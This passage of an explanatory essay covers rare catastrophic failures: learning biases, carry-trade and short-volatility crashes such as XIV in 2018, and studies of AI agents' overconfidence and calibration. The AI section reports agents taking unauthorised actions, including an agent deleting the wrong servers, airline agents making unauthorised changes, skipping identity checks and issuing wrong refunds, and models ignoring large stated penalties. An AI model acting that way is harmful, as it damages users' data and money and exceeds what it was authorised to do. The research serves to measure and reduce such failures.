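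These models may have been reacting to an early success with the other option rather than an early loss, since either would have had the same effect. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models choosing between two options hardly reacted to losses. When both options were equally good, at the strictest settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after about 3 percent of losses and GPT-4.1 after about 9 percent. A model this rigid would keep taking an action after it had failed, which is the opposite of the hot stove effect.

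### When each bias wins

Until the action first fails, the agent has experienced nothing that would make it too cautious, so it underweights the risk of failure. At failure rates near 0.1 percent, that period usually lasts for hundreds of tries. After a failure, whether the agent underweights or overweights the risk depends on whether it keeps seeing new results and how long it remembers the old ones.

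An agent that sees what it would have earned by acting keeps seeing successes after a failure, even if it stops acting. This is why full feedback weakens the hot stove effect, and why the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment could return to the gamble so quickly. People who can't avoid an activity also keep experiencing successes. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, then took more risks again in the third month. In another study, of 1,300 settlements that had suffered major floods, people moved back towards the river in the second generation. Avoidance can last much longer when people are free to stay away. Those who lived through economic crises such as the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards.

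Both biases can occur in the same group of agents. Suppose many agents take the action in the running example 100 times at a failure rate of 0.2 percent. Those that have failed at least once then stop, and the others take it 200 more times. Each agent estimates the action's value from its own average result. About 55 percent have seen only successes and estimate a gain of 10 dollars per action. The 18 percent that stopped early estimate a loss of at least 90 dollars. The average estimate is a loss of about 21 dollars, about twice the true loss of 10, even though most of the agents think the action is profitable. Denrell's finding that most learners become too pessimistic holds for symmetric payoffs, but the payoffs here are extremely lopsided.

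Denrell and March point out that weakening the hot stove effect also has a drawback. Agents that learn more slowly, or remember less reliably, are less likely to reject a good option because of early bad luck, but they also persist longer with bad ones. If an action is bad, with a failure rate of 0.2 percent, an agent that gives up for good after its first failure loses 5,000 dollars on average. If the action is good, with a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the same agent acts 2,000 times and earns 10,000 dollars on average, then misses an average of 5 dollars on each later opportunity. An agent that ignores failures keeps earning an average of 5 dollars each time it takes the good action, but loses an average of 10 dollars each time it takes the bad one. Unless good actions are at least twice as common as bad ones, giving up after a failure leaves the agent with more money in the long run,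 provided it can survive that failure.

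## What carry trades and volatility selling show

For decades, traders have collected small, regular gains at the risk of a rare large loss, and researchers can measure the results from historical prices. The best-studied examples are the currency carry trade and volatility selling. Both have made money on average over long periods, even counting the crashes. A crash alone therefore doesn't show that traders misjudged the risk, because they may have understood it and accepted it for the average return.

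### How the gains and losses arise

In a currency carry trade, a trader borrows in a currency with low interest rates and lends in one with high rates. Suppose a trader borrows 10,000 dollars' worth of yen at 1 percent a year, converts it to Australian dollars, and lends it at 6 percent. If the exchange rate doesn't change, the trader earns about 40 dollars a month. If the Australian dollar suddenly falls 20 percent against the yen, the trader loses about 2,000 dollars, or four years of gains. If each month counts as one action, the break-even failure rate is 40/2,040, or about 2 percent.

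In the standard theory, uncovered interest parity, this trade earns nothing on average because the high-interest currency loses just enough value to cancel the extra interest. In practice, high-interest currencies have tended to rise a little, with occasional crashes. *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes* (Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen, 2009) attributes many of these crashes to forced selling. Carry traders often borrow heavily, and their lenders hold some of the traders' own money as security, called margin. When the Australian dollar drops, traders lose money and lenders demand more margin. Traders who can't pay have to sell their Australian dollars, which pushes the price down further and causes losses for other traders. Gains don't force anyone to buy in the same way, so the falls are sharper than the rises.

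Traders who sell volatility bet that prices will move less than option prices imply. They can do this with a variance swap, which pays the seller the variance implied by option prices at the start minus the variance that then occurs. Variance is volatility squared, so big moves count heavily. If a trader sells at an implied volatility of 20 percent and actual volatility is 15 percent, the gain is proportional to 0.2² − 0.15², or 0.0175. If a crash drives volatility to 80 percent, the loss on the same scale is 0.8² − 0.2², or 0.6, about 34 times the gain.

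### Sharpe ratios and negative skew

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the return on safe lending, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The standard deviation counts deviations above and below the mean equally, so researchers also look at skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Symmetric returns have zero skewness, while mostly small gains with a few large losses produce negative skew.

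Brunnermeier and colleagues studied eight major currencies against the US dollar from 1986 to 2006. The higher a currency's average interest rate, the more negative its skewness tended to be. The yen, which had the lowest rates, had an average skewness of +0.32, while the Australian dollar's was −0.32. They also tracked a portfolio formed each quarter by buying the three currencies with the highest rates and selling the three with the lowest. It had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.78, almost twice the US stock market's 0.41, and a quarterly skewness of −0.98, close to the stock market's −0.88. Adding more currencies to the portfolio didn't reduce the skew, which suggests that the high-interest currencies crash together.

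The evidence for forced selling is weaker. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the US stock market over the next month, tends to jump when investors are under strain. In weeks when it rose, speculators cut their carry positions and carry trades lost money on average. But changes in the VIX explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the carry portfolio's weekly returns.

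Jurek (2009), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, followed nine carry trades against the US dollar. From 1990 to 2007 they earned 4.4 percent a year above safe lending, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. In 2008 they lost about 20 percent, more than four years of average gains, which lowered the Sharpe ratio for 1990 to 2008 to 0.57. The skewness of the monthly returns over that longer period was −1.62, nearly twice as large as the stock market's.

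This skewness is mild compared with that of the running example, where a failure rate of 0.05 percent gives a skewness of about −45. An action with only two possible results and a skewness of −1.62 would fail about 19 percent of the time. Monthly carry returns are therefore better evidence about fairly common losses than about actions that fail once in a thousand tries.

Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Premia*, compared many strategies in stocks, bonds, currencies and options. To measure skewness, they ranked each strategy's returns from the smallest to the largest, ignoring the sign, and added them up in that order. In the US stock market since 1928, the largest 5 percent of daily returns wiped out half of what the other 95 percent had earned. From such curves they calculated their own skewness score, which isn't comparable with Jurek's. Across strategies, the Sharpe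 ratio rose almost in a straight line as the score became more negative:

Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/3 − score/4.

The table compares this line with some of their results.

| Strategy | Skewness score | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency carry, 20 countries, 1974–2014 | −0.94 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Selling variance swaps on six markets, 1996–2014 | −4.61 | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| The same, S&P 500 stock index only | −4.64 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
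| The same, pound against dollar only | −5.01 | 0.38 | 1.59 |

The line fits broad types of strategy better than single markets. Selling variance swaps on the pound was about as skewed as selling them on American stocks but paid far less. Among the broad types, the clearest exception is trend following, buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling. It had positive skew and still made money, so Lempérière and colleagues, who all worked at a hedge fund, conclude that its profits aren't compensation for crash risk.

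Negative skew and high returns may go together for two reasons. Option sellers face large losses from the start, so they demand a high price. In a carry trade, the interest attracts a crowd of investors, who then create the danger of a rush to sell. If the crowd creates the danger, the failure rate rises as the trade becomes popular, and a record from quieter years will understate it.

### Losses missing from the record

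If the 20 percent fall in the yen example comes in 2.5 percent of months, the trade loses about 11 dollars a month on average. But a five-year record has a 22 percent chance of containing no such fall, in which case it would show a steady profit of 2,400 dollars. Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, whose fixed exchange rate held for years while investors feared the devaluation that came in 1976. The peso problem is an extreme case of the sampling error described earlier.

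The Sharpe ratio does not protect against overconfidence. If the action in the running example has always succeeded, every result is a gain of 10 dollars, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite.

In one case from the 1990s, the loss never came. Italy, Portugal and Spain had high interest rates before they adopted the euro, and traders lent there hoping the new currency would succeed. It did, and they profited. If it had failed, the lira, escudo and peseta would have fallen heavily against the German mark. *The Carry Trade* (Daniel, Hodrick and Lu, 2014) excludes these currencies from its data for that reason. We can't tell from the traders' profits whether they judged the chance of failure correctly, because the euro was launched only once.

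### Leverage chosen in calm markets

Leverage means taking a position larger than one's own money. Many traders set it by recent volatility, so a strategy that has been half as volatile gets twice the leverage. If the strategy looks calm only because the crash hasn't come yet, this rule makes the position largest just before the crash.

Leverage multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't change the break-even failure rate for the average return, but it changes the failure rate at which the trader's wealth stops growing. The table shows both rates for the yen trade, ignoring extra borrowing costs.

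| Position as a multiple of own money | Result in a normal month | Result in a crash | Break-even rate for average return | Break-even rate for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4% | −20% | 1.96% | 1.76% |
| 2 | +0.8% | −40% | 1.96% | 1.54% |
| 4 | +1.6% | −80% | 1.96% | 0.98% |
| 5 | +2.0% | −100% | 1.96% | none above zero |

If crashes happen in 1.2 percent of months, the trade makes money on average at any leverage. But a trader who reinvests everything at four times leverage will lose money in the long run.

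In the published version of the carry study, Daniel, Hodrick and Lu (2017), sizing positions by predicted risk barely changed the volatility of an equally weighted carry portfolio from 1976 to 2013, but it doubled the worst daily loss, from 2.8 to 5.6 percent. It did help a portfolio that put more money into the currencies with the largest interest gaps, where the worst peak-to-trough decline shrank from 21.5 to 10.2 percent. Reducing positions as volatility rises helps in a slow decline, when there is time to do it, but not when a shock arrives on a calm day.

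### The collapse of February 2018

Credit Suisse issued XIV, a note that ordinary investors could buy like a share. It tracked the inverse of an index of VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX. If the index fell 1 percent in a day, XIV gained about 1 percent, and if the index rose 1 percent, XIV lost about 1 percent. Markets were unusually calm in 2017, and *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows*, an article published before the collapse, reports that three of the five largest products of this kind had almost doubled in value in a year.

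The same article reports warnings about the products, including fears of a "doom-loop" and issuers' recommendation that they be used only for short-term trading, although some investors were holding them for longer. On 17 May, a 1.8 percent fall in American stocks had been enough to make XIV fall 17 percent.

The danger came from how these products adjusted their positions at the end of each day. The table shows an inverse product like XIV and a product that doubles the daily change in VIX futures. Each starts with $100, and the futures rise 10 percent.

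| | Inverse product | Double product |
|---|---|---|
| Futures position at the start | −100 dollars | 200 dollars |
| Assets after the rise | 90 dollars | 120 dollars |
| Futures position after the rise | −110 dollars | 220 dollars |
| Position needed for the next day | −90 dollars | 240 dollars |
| Futures the product must buy | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |

So the two products, which made opposite bets, had to buy the same futures at the same time of day. Their purchases raised the price, which forced them to buy more. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the assets of four such products at about 4 billion dollars at the end of 2017. At that size, a 30 percent rise in the futures would require purchases of about 2.4 billion dollars, before counting the effect of the purchases on the price.

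On Friday, 2 February, stocks fell about 2 percent and the VIX rose to 17. In BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled*, one trader recalls thinking that this made a collapse slightly less likely, since it is harder for the VIX to double from a higher level. On Monday the VIX jumped 20 points, its largest daily rise since the 1987 crash. By about 3:30 pm, other traders were apparently buying VIX futures ahead of the purchases they knew the products would have to make. At 4:08 pm, traders exchanged almost 116,000 contracts in one minute, about a quarter of the market.

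The index of VIX futures rose 115 percent that day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *S&P Dow Jones Indices to Pay SEC $9M for VIX Index Mispricing* (2021). But an undisclosed quality control feature froze the published index at times between 4:00 and 5:08 pm, so investors who relied on it would have seen out-of-date values during the collapse.

XIV fell from $109 to $99 by the stock market's close and then to $15 in after-hours trading, as *XIV hedging rule helped protect Credit Suisse* reports. The BIS puts the loss at 84 percent, and Reuters' *Credit Suisse Must Face Lawsuit over U.S. 'Volatility' Crash* (2021) puts it at 96 percent. The note's terms allowed Credit Suisse to end it after a daily loss of 80 percent or more, and the bank did so, which left investors no chance to wait for a recovery.

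Earlier records could hardly have shown this failure rate, because it depended on how large the products had become. CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, a summary of a 2021 study, attributes the failure to the products' daily adjustments combined with their large share of the VIX futures market. In 2011 that market was less than a third of its 2017 size. An investor who counted bad days in the products' history would have been measuring their risk from when they were smaller and safer.

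### The carry unwinding of August 2024

In the summer of 2024, many traders were borrowing yen to invest elsewhere. Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) roughly estimate these positions at 250 billion dollars in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, but say that gaps in the data probably make this figure too low. Volatility had been low for a long time, and American hedge funds had been increasing their leverage.

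The trigger was small. The Bank of Japan raised interest rates, and on 2 August the US published somewhat disappointing employment figures. On Monday, 5 August, the main Japanese stock index fell 12 percent, and the VIX briefly rose above 60. The yen jumped as traders bought it to repay their loans. Japan's clearing house, which guarantees trades, raised the margin it required on some stock positions by 60 to 80 percent. Bitcoin fell by up to 20 percent, probably in part because traders had to sell whatever they could to meet margin demands like these.

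By Friday, American stocks had recovered all their losses since Monday, and Japanese stocks most of theirs. Traders who could hold on lost little, while those whose lenders forced them to sell on Monday missed the recovery, so the loss from a failure depended heavily on leverage. Exchange rates moved less than in the best-known past carry crashes, and Aquilina and colleagues saw signs that some traders were already rebuilding their positions by the end of the month.

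### Fair pay for bearing risk

If carry traders and volatility sellers are in effect insurers, their average gains are payment for agreeing to bear the losses from occasional crashes. The near-linear relation that Lempérière and colleagues found fits this view well.

Carry trades may look profitable only because the worst crashes are missing from the record. If so, the cost of fairly priced insurance against a crash should use up the profit. In a later version of his paper, Jurek (2013) tested this by combining carry trades in ten major currencies with options that pay out after a large fall. The insured trades still made money between 1999 and 2012. Compensation for crash risk accounted for at most a third of the return, and less than a tenth before trading costs. The volatility implied by option prices would have had to be about 40 percent higher to wipe out the insured profit.

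This is good evidence against a simple peso problem, but the result has not been stable. In the 2009 draft, using data up to 2008, the insured profits of portfolios with no net bet on the dollar were indistinguishable from zero. The test also assumes that the options were fairly priced. If option sellers also underestimated crashes, the insurance was too cheap, and the insured profit would make crash risk look less important than it was.

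Daniel and colleagues question whether carry losses are crashes. The worst decline of their equally weighted portfolio was 12.0 percent over 93 days, and the worst decline of their portfolio weighted by interest rate gaps was 21.5 percent over 162 days. When they simulated 10,000 histories by drawing the daily returns in random order, few had declines as frequent and severe as the real ones. Bad days therefore tended to cluster, and a trader who noticed a cluster early might have escaped part of the loss. This makes carry less like the running example, in which the whole loss comes at once. They also found that most of the profit came from betting for or against the US dollar as a whole, a strategy whose returns had little skew.

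Bekaert and Panayotov (2019), in *Good Carry, Bad Carry*, go further and reject the crash explanation. If investors were paid for bearing negative skew, the trades with the most negative skew should have earned the most. They built 21 carry trades that each used the Australian dollar, the yen, the Swiss franc and two other currencies. From 1984 to 2014, all 21 had lower Sharpe ratios and more negative skew than a trade using all ten major currencies. For each of the 21, they also built a trade from the five currencies it left out. Of these, 14 had higher Sharpe ratios than the ten-currency trade, and 16 had less negative or positive skew.

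The 21 trades share three currencies, so they provide much less evidence than 21 separate tests would. But Bekaert and Panayotov also tested a rule that chose which currencies to drop using only past data. Dropping up to seven raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.32 to 0.61 and made the skew positive, though both improvements were only marginally significant. Lempérière and colleagues used 20 countries instead of ten currencies and found that more skewed carry trades did pay more. The choice of currencies seems to matter a lot, and neither result settles why carry trades are profitable.

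### Misjudged risk and accepted risk

You can't tell what a trader believes from the price. An insurer selling the 10-dollar policy in the running example might estimate a failure rate of 0.05 percent and add 5 dollars for bearing the risk. Another might estimate 0.1 percent and add nothing. Both charge 10 dollars, and their accounts look the same. Only the first insurer is right if the true rate is 0.05 percent, but both are overconfident if it is 0.2 percent.

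The best evidence of misjudgement in the currency studies is the price of insurance against a crash. Brunnermeier and colleagues found that after a currency had done well, its returns were more negatively skewed, yet insurance against a fall was cheaper. Jurek found the same for carry trades in a larger set of currencies. Traders would produce this pattern if they gave too much weight to recent results, as people who learn from experience tend to do. But traders with accurate estimates could produce it too. After a crash they have less money and can't afford another loss, so they will pay more for protection even if they know the danger has fallen.

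The evidence of misjudgement is stronger for XIV. Few of the ordinary investors who bought it seem to have known about the daily adjustments, according to BloombergQuint, and the issuers advised against holding it for the long term. Credit Suisse had less to lose, because since 2016 it had required firms that wanted new notes to supply hedges for them. Investors who say they lost 1.8 billion dollars are suing the bank, alleging that it deliberately caused the collapse and made at least 475 million dollars from it. Cohen Milstein's *Consol. Third Amended Complaint* (2026) shows that the suit was continuing in March 2026. If the allegations are true, the investors and the bank had very different estimates of the same risk, much as the SEC alleged of LJM's clients and managers.

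Anyone who held a broad, unleveraged portfolio of carry trades through 2008 still came out ahead over the full period, so carry trades as a whole don't fit the pattern of an agent that keeps choosing a losing action. Individual traders, especially those with high leverage, may have lost money through overconfidence, but market returns aren't enough to identify them. That would require records, made before the crash, of how likely traders thought a crash was.

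## How well AI agents judge their chances, and what their worst errors cost

AI agents are easier to study than traders because they state a chance of success whenever asked, and researchers can then check what happened. The stated chances have mostly been far too high. But nearly all the evidence comes from difficult tasks that agents often fail, so it applies only indirectly to actions that fail once in a thousand tries.

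### Estimates before, during and after a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks, warned it that a failure could be very costly, and asked how likely it was to solve each one, then had it try them. Every model overestimated its success rate.

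Most models could still tell, better than chance, which tasks they would solve. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Newer and larger models generally didn't score higher. Among the Claude models, though, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to score higher. Models that normally reason before answering had to give their estimates without reasoning in this experiment, because otherwise they could have solved the task first.

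Another experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which an agent had to fix a problem in an existing program using up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, the agent gave a new estimate of its chance of success. For most of the ten models, the estimates didn't improve as the agent got to know the task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the two were easier to tell apart for a few steps, until confidence on the failed tasks caught up. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

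*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 harder programming tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked. The reviewer could explore the code but not change it. In a variant, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

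| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, estimate before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, review that looks for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent before the work started. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30 percent.

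For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did, even though the reviewer had more information. With 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success before starting because it couldn't look up the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82 percent after seeing a neat solution, but the solution failed.

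Agents can also be underconfident. When the researchers asked for estimates during the work, Claude's average fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate of 27 percent. Its confidence fell more on tasks it went on to solve (46 percentage points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Anyone who stopped the agent when it began to doubt itself would have cut off successful runs at least as often as failing ones.

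### Decisions at even stakes

An inflated estimate does harm only if the agent acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their remaining experiment by offering models work contracts, which they could decline. A model earned 1 dollar for a correct program and lost 1 dollar for a wrong one. The researchers drew half the tasks from 271 that every model could solve and half from 193 that none could. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that accepted only the solvable tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

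Each model saw nine contracts in a row and learned the result of each one it accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It didn't get better at telling likely successes from likely failures, so the gain came from declining more of the contracts it was less sure about. Every model was still overconfident after nine contracts, even though the ones it accepted had often failed.

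The researchers then asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. For each amount of profit so far, they looked for a threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers used them to work out how heavily each model seemed to weigh losses against gains. Suppose a model with no profit accepts only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70 percent. At exactly 70 percent it is indifferent, so 0.7 times the value of winning a dollar equals 0.3 times the value of losing one. Losing a dollar then counts about 2.3 times as much as winning one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational, and that the models did badly because their estimates were too high.

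The evidence for rationality is a little weaker than it looks. The second part of the test required a model to prefer more money to less, but any threshold between 0 and 100 percent passes, so models could fail only the first part. The apparent risk aversion may also come from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that followed this advice and discounted its own estimates would demand more than 50 percent before accepting, even if it weren't risk averse.

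When a failure loses as much as a success gains, even large errors in judging the chances of success are often harmless, as with the 10-dollar bet described earlier. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would become more careful if a failure lost hundreds of times as much as a success gained.

### Decisions at very uneven stakes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers gave ten models exam questions worth 1 point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. For several penalties, the table shows the confidence needed to break even and the average score of a hypothetical model that answers every question and is right 94 percent of the time.

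| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to break even | Average result if 94% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 0.88 points |
| 10 points | 90.9% | 0.34 points |
| 100 points | 99.0% | −5.06 points |
| 999 points (as in the running example) | 99.9% | −59 points |

The real models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

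Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even rule to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. This improved every model's score on the hardest questions. For penalties of 10 points or more, they report scores on a scale where declining every question scores 0 and getting every question wrong scores close to −1. GPT-5 nano, whose stated confidence averaged 51 percent, rose from −0.69 to almost 0. Gemini 3 Flash, whose confidence averaged 89 percent, rose only from −0.52 to −0.17. Even with the rule, inflated confidence kept all ten models below zero on these questions, so they would have scored better by declining every one.

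These results seem to contradict the finding that models act consistently on their estimates. The difference may come from the wording. The contract experiment asked for a yes-or-no decision before any work, while the exam instructions asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged it from declining. It's also possible that models ignore the stakes but still act consistently when the stakes are even. Model size may matter too, since many of the exam models were small, cheap versions. As described earlier, He and colleagues made a small model more cautious by training it on confidence targets, so training can change the habit of always answering.

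The largest penalty, relative to the gain, was only a tenth as large as the loss in the running example. The questions were also much harder than near-certain actions, and wrong answers had no real consequences. The experiment shows that models can ignore a large stated loss, which is worrying for an agent that can delete things, but it didn't test such an agent directly.

### Reviewers that look for bugs

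Overconfidence may be easier to reduce in a reviewer than in the agent that does the work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to search for bugs first, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed solutions given at least a 70 percent chance of success fell from 72 to 45 percent. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 percent chance because it matched the surrounding code, but the fix failed. The bug-seeking reviewer had given it 25 percent after following the data further and noticing that another function would leave the new field out.

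Some of this improvement may come simply from lowering all the estimates. For GPT, the new instruction lowered them by about 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 points for those that didn't. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews did far better, reducing the calibration error to 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed solutions and 5 for working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two reviewers found real problems, though neither difference was statistically significant. The closer review also cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

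Several models don't necessarily give independent opinions. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether the task would succeed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. When the reviewers looked for bugs, they agreed on 44 percent of the tasks and were right on 38 percent of those. If three models share the same false assumption about a folder, all three will approve its deletion.

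### Agents that ask about unclear requests

Grigorev's agent deleted the wrong servers because it misread the situation, and its confidence that the command would run was irrelevant. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) separates these two kinds of doubt. At each step, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how confident it is in its next action and how unclear the request is. If it rates the lack of clarity at 0.5 or higher, it must ask the user to clarify.

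Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a text-based household game, and removed details from half the requests, so an agent might be told to "put a mug somewhere". In the household game, GPT-5.1 asked about 48 percent of the incomplete requests with the new method, compared with 26 percent when it stated only one confidence number, and 94 percent of its requests for clarification were warranted. In the shop, the share of incomplete requests that GLM-4.7 asked about rose from 30 to 83 percent with the method, but GPT-5.1's share was only 10 percent with it and 8 percent without it.

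The method didn't eliminate overconfidence. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was too high in every test and with every method, and its calibration errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. The extra questions may also have made the agents worse at their tasks. Averaged over all models and tests, the success rate fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. On simulated websites, however, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32 to 19 percent. Matsnev thinks the agents used up reasoning on whether the request was clear and had less left for the task.

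Matsnev also found that an apparent measure of an agent's foresight can instead reflect how many steps it took. In the household game, one formula for combining the confidence scores from all the steps of an attempt seemed to predict failure very well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. But the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94 when Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers, because failed attempts took more steps and the formula gave lower results for longer attempts regardless of the agent's confidence.

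### Training agents to predict failure

Another approach is to reward an agent for accurate estimates during training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model. In the household game, the agent tried each task six times and stated its confidence at every step. Once an attempt was over, each of its steps received a reward of

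1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. The agent therefore does best by stating the true chance.

The training, which also included small bonuses for spreading out the estimates, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the game. In separate tests on recorded attempts at three kinds of task, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The length of the attempts accounts for part of the rise. A formula using only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's text scored 0.79–0.86. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained agents still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained ones were close to chance.

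The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task was harder. This second ability may matter more for near-certain actions, because an agent that deletes old folders every day almost always succeeds and needs to recognise the rare day when something is different.

This kind of reward also does little to correct small errors near certainty. An agent that states 77 percent and succeeds 22 percent of the time loses 0.55², or about 0.30, of its average reward. The agent in the running example is off by only 0.0015, so it loses 0.0015², or about two millionths. Training would hardly affect that error, although it is large enough to make the action lose money. Under a logarithmic reward, which Hathidara also tried, the same error would lower the average reward by about 0.0013. In an online-shopping test, where failures were common,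 the two rewards worked about equally well. The agents also had to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so they couldn't state 99.95 percent.

### Reliability across repeated runs

A test that runs each task once can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore ran each task five times, with 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks, which involve web searches and files, and 26 tasks handling airline customers' bookings and refunds. They also reworded the instructions, caused tools to fail, and, once the agents had finished, asked them how confident they were.

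Over two years of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Many models that could solve a task still failed it on some of the five runs. Most handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make them fail.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially in Claude. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If it succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks and always puts its chance of success at 70 percent, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't be used to tell which tasks it will fail.

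With perfect calibration alone, the agent in the running example would know that it should stop, since 0.2 percent of its actions fail. To keep acting without a loss, it would have to recognise and decline enough of the actions that would fail to halve the failure rate among the rest. Suppose its confidence levels for actions that succeed and for actions that fail follow two bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.64, the best figure in the programming study, it would have to decline about 71 percent of its actions to break even. That share would be about 27 percent with an AUROC of 0.75 and about 9 percent with an AUROC of 0.85.

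Errors in a test can also make agents look overconfident. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as a wrong answer key, in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. Almost all the agents then appeared better calibrated, because they were no longer penalized for being confident in correct answers. A test of near-certain actions would need an almost perfect answer key, just as measuring rare harmful responses requires an almost perfect judge.

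### The worst violations

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the quality of confidence estimates into one reliability score. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent could still get an excellent average. They prefer to treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

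In the airline tasks, another language model checked the full transcripts for changes the customer hadn't authorised, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks, and exceptions to company policy made under pressure. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The most serious violations the researchers mention are exposing customers' data and getting financial transactions wrong. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models had far fewer violations of any kind.

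Even the separate safety score makes rare disasters look small. It subtracts from 1 the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, where each violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The worst violation therefore counts only four times as much as a minor one. An agent that makes four minor mistakes in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that makes none but wipes a database once. These weights are reasonable for comparing customer-service agents, but a user deciding whether to let an agent delete data would have to replace them with actual losses.

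The larger obstacle is that the test gives only 130 results per model, from 26 tasks run five times each. If an agent caused a disaster in 0.1 percent of runs, the test would have an 88 percent chance of including none. At 0.2 percent, the chance would still be 77 percent, so the test could hardly distinguish an action that breaks even from one that loses 10 dollars on average.

By the rule of three, 130 independent runs without a disaster would rule out only disaster rates above about 2.3 percent. But the runs may not be independent, because each task was run five times in the same situation. If the outcome depends entirely on the situation, the test contains only 26 separate chances to fail, and a perfect record rules out only rates above about 11 percent. The general assistant tasks provide 825 runs, but an agent with a disaster rate of 0.1 percent would still have a 44 percent chance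 of completing them all without a disaster. The researchers designed their tests to compare agents that fail often, and the samples are large enough for that.

### Failures on easy questions

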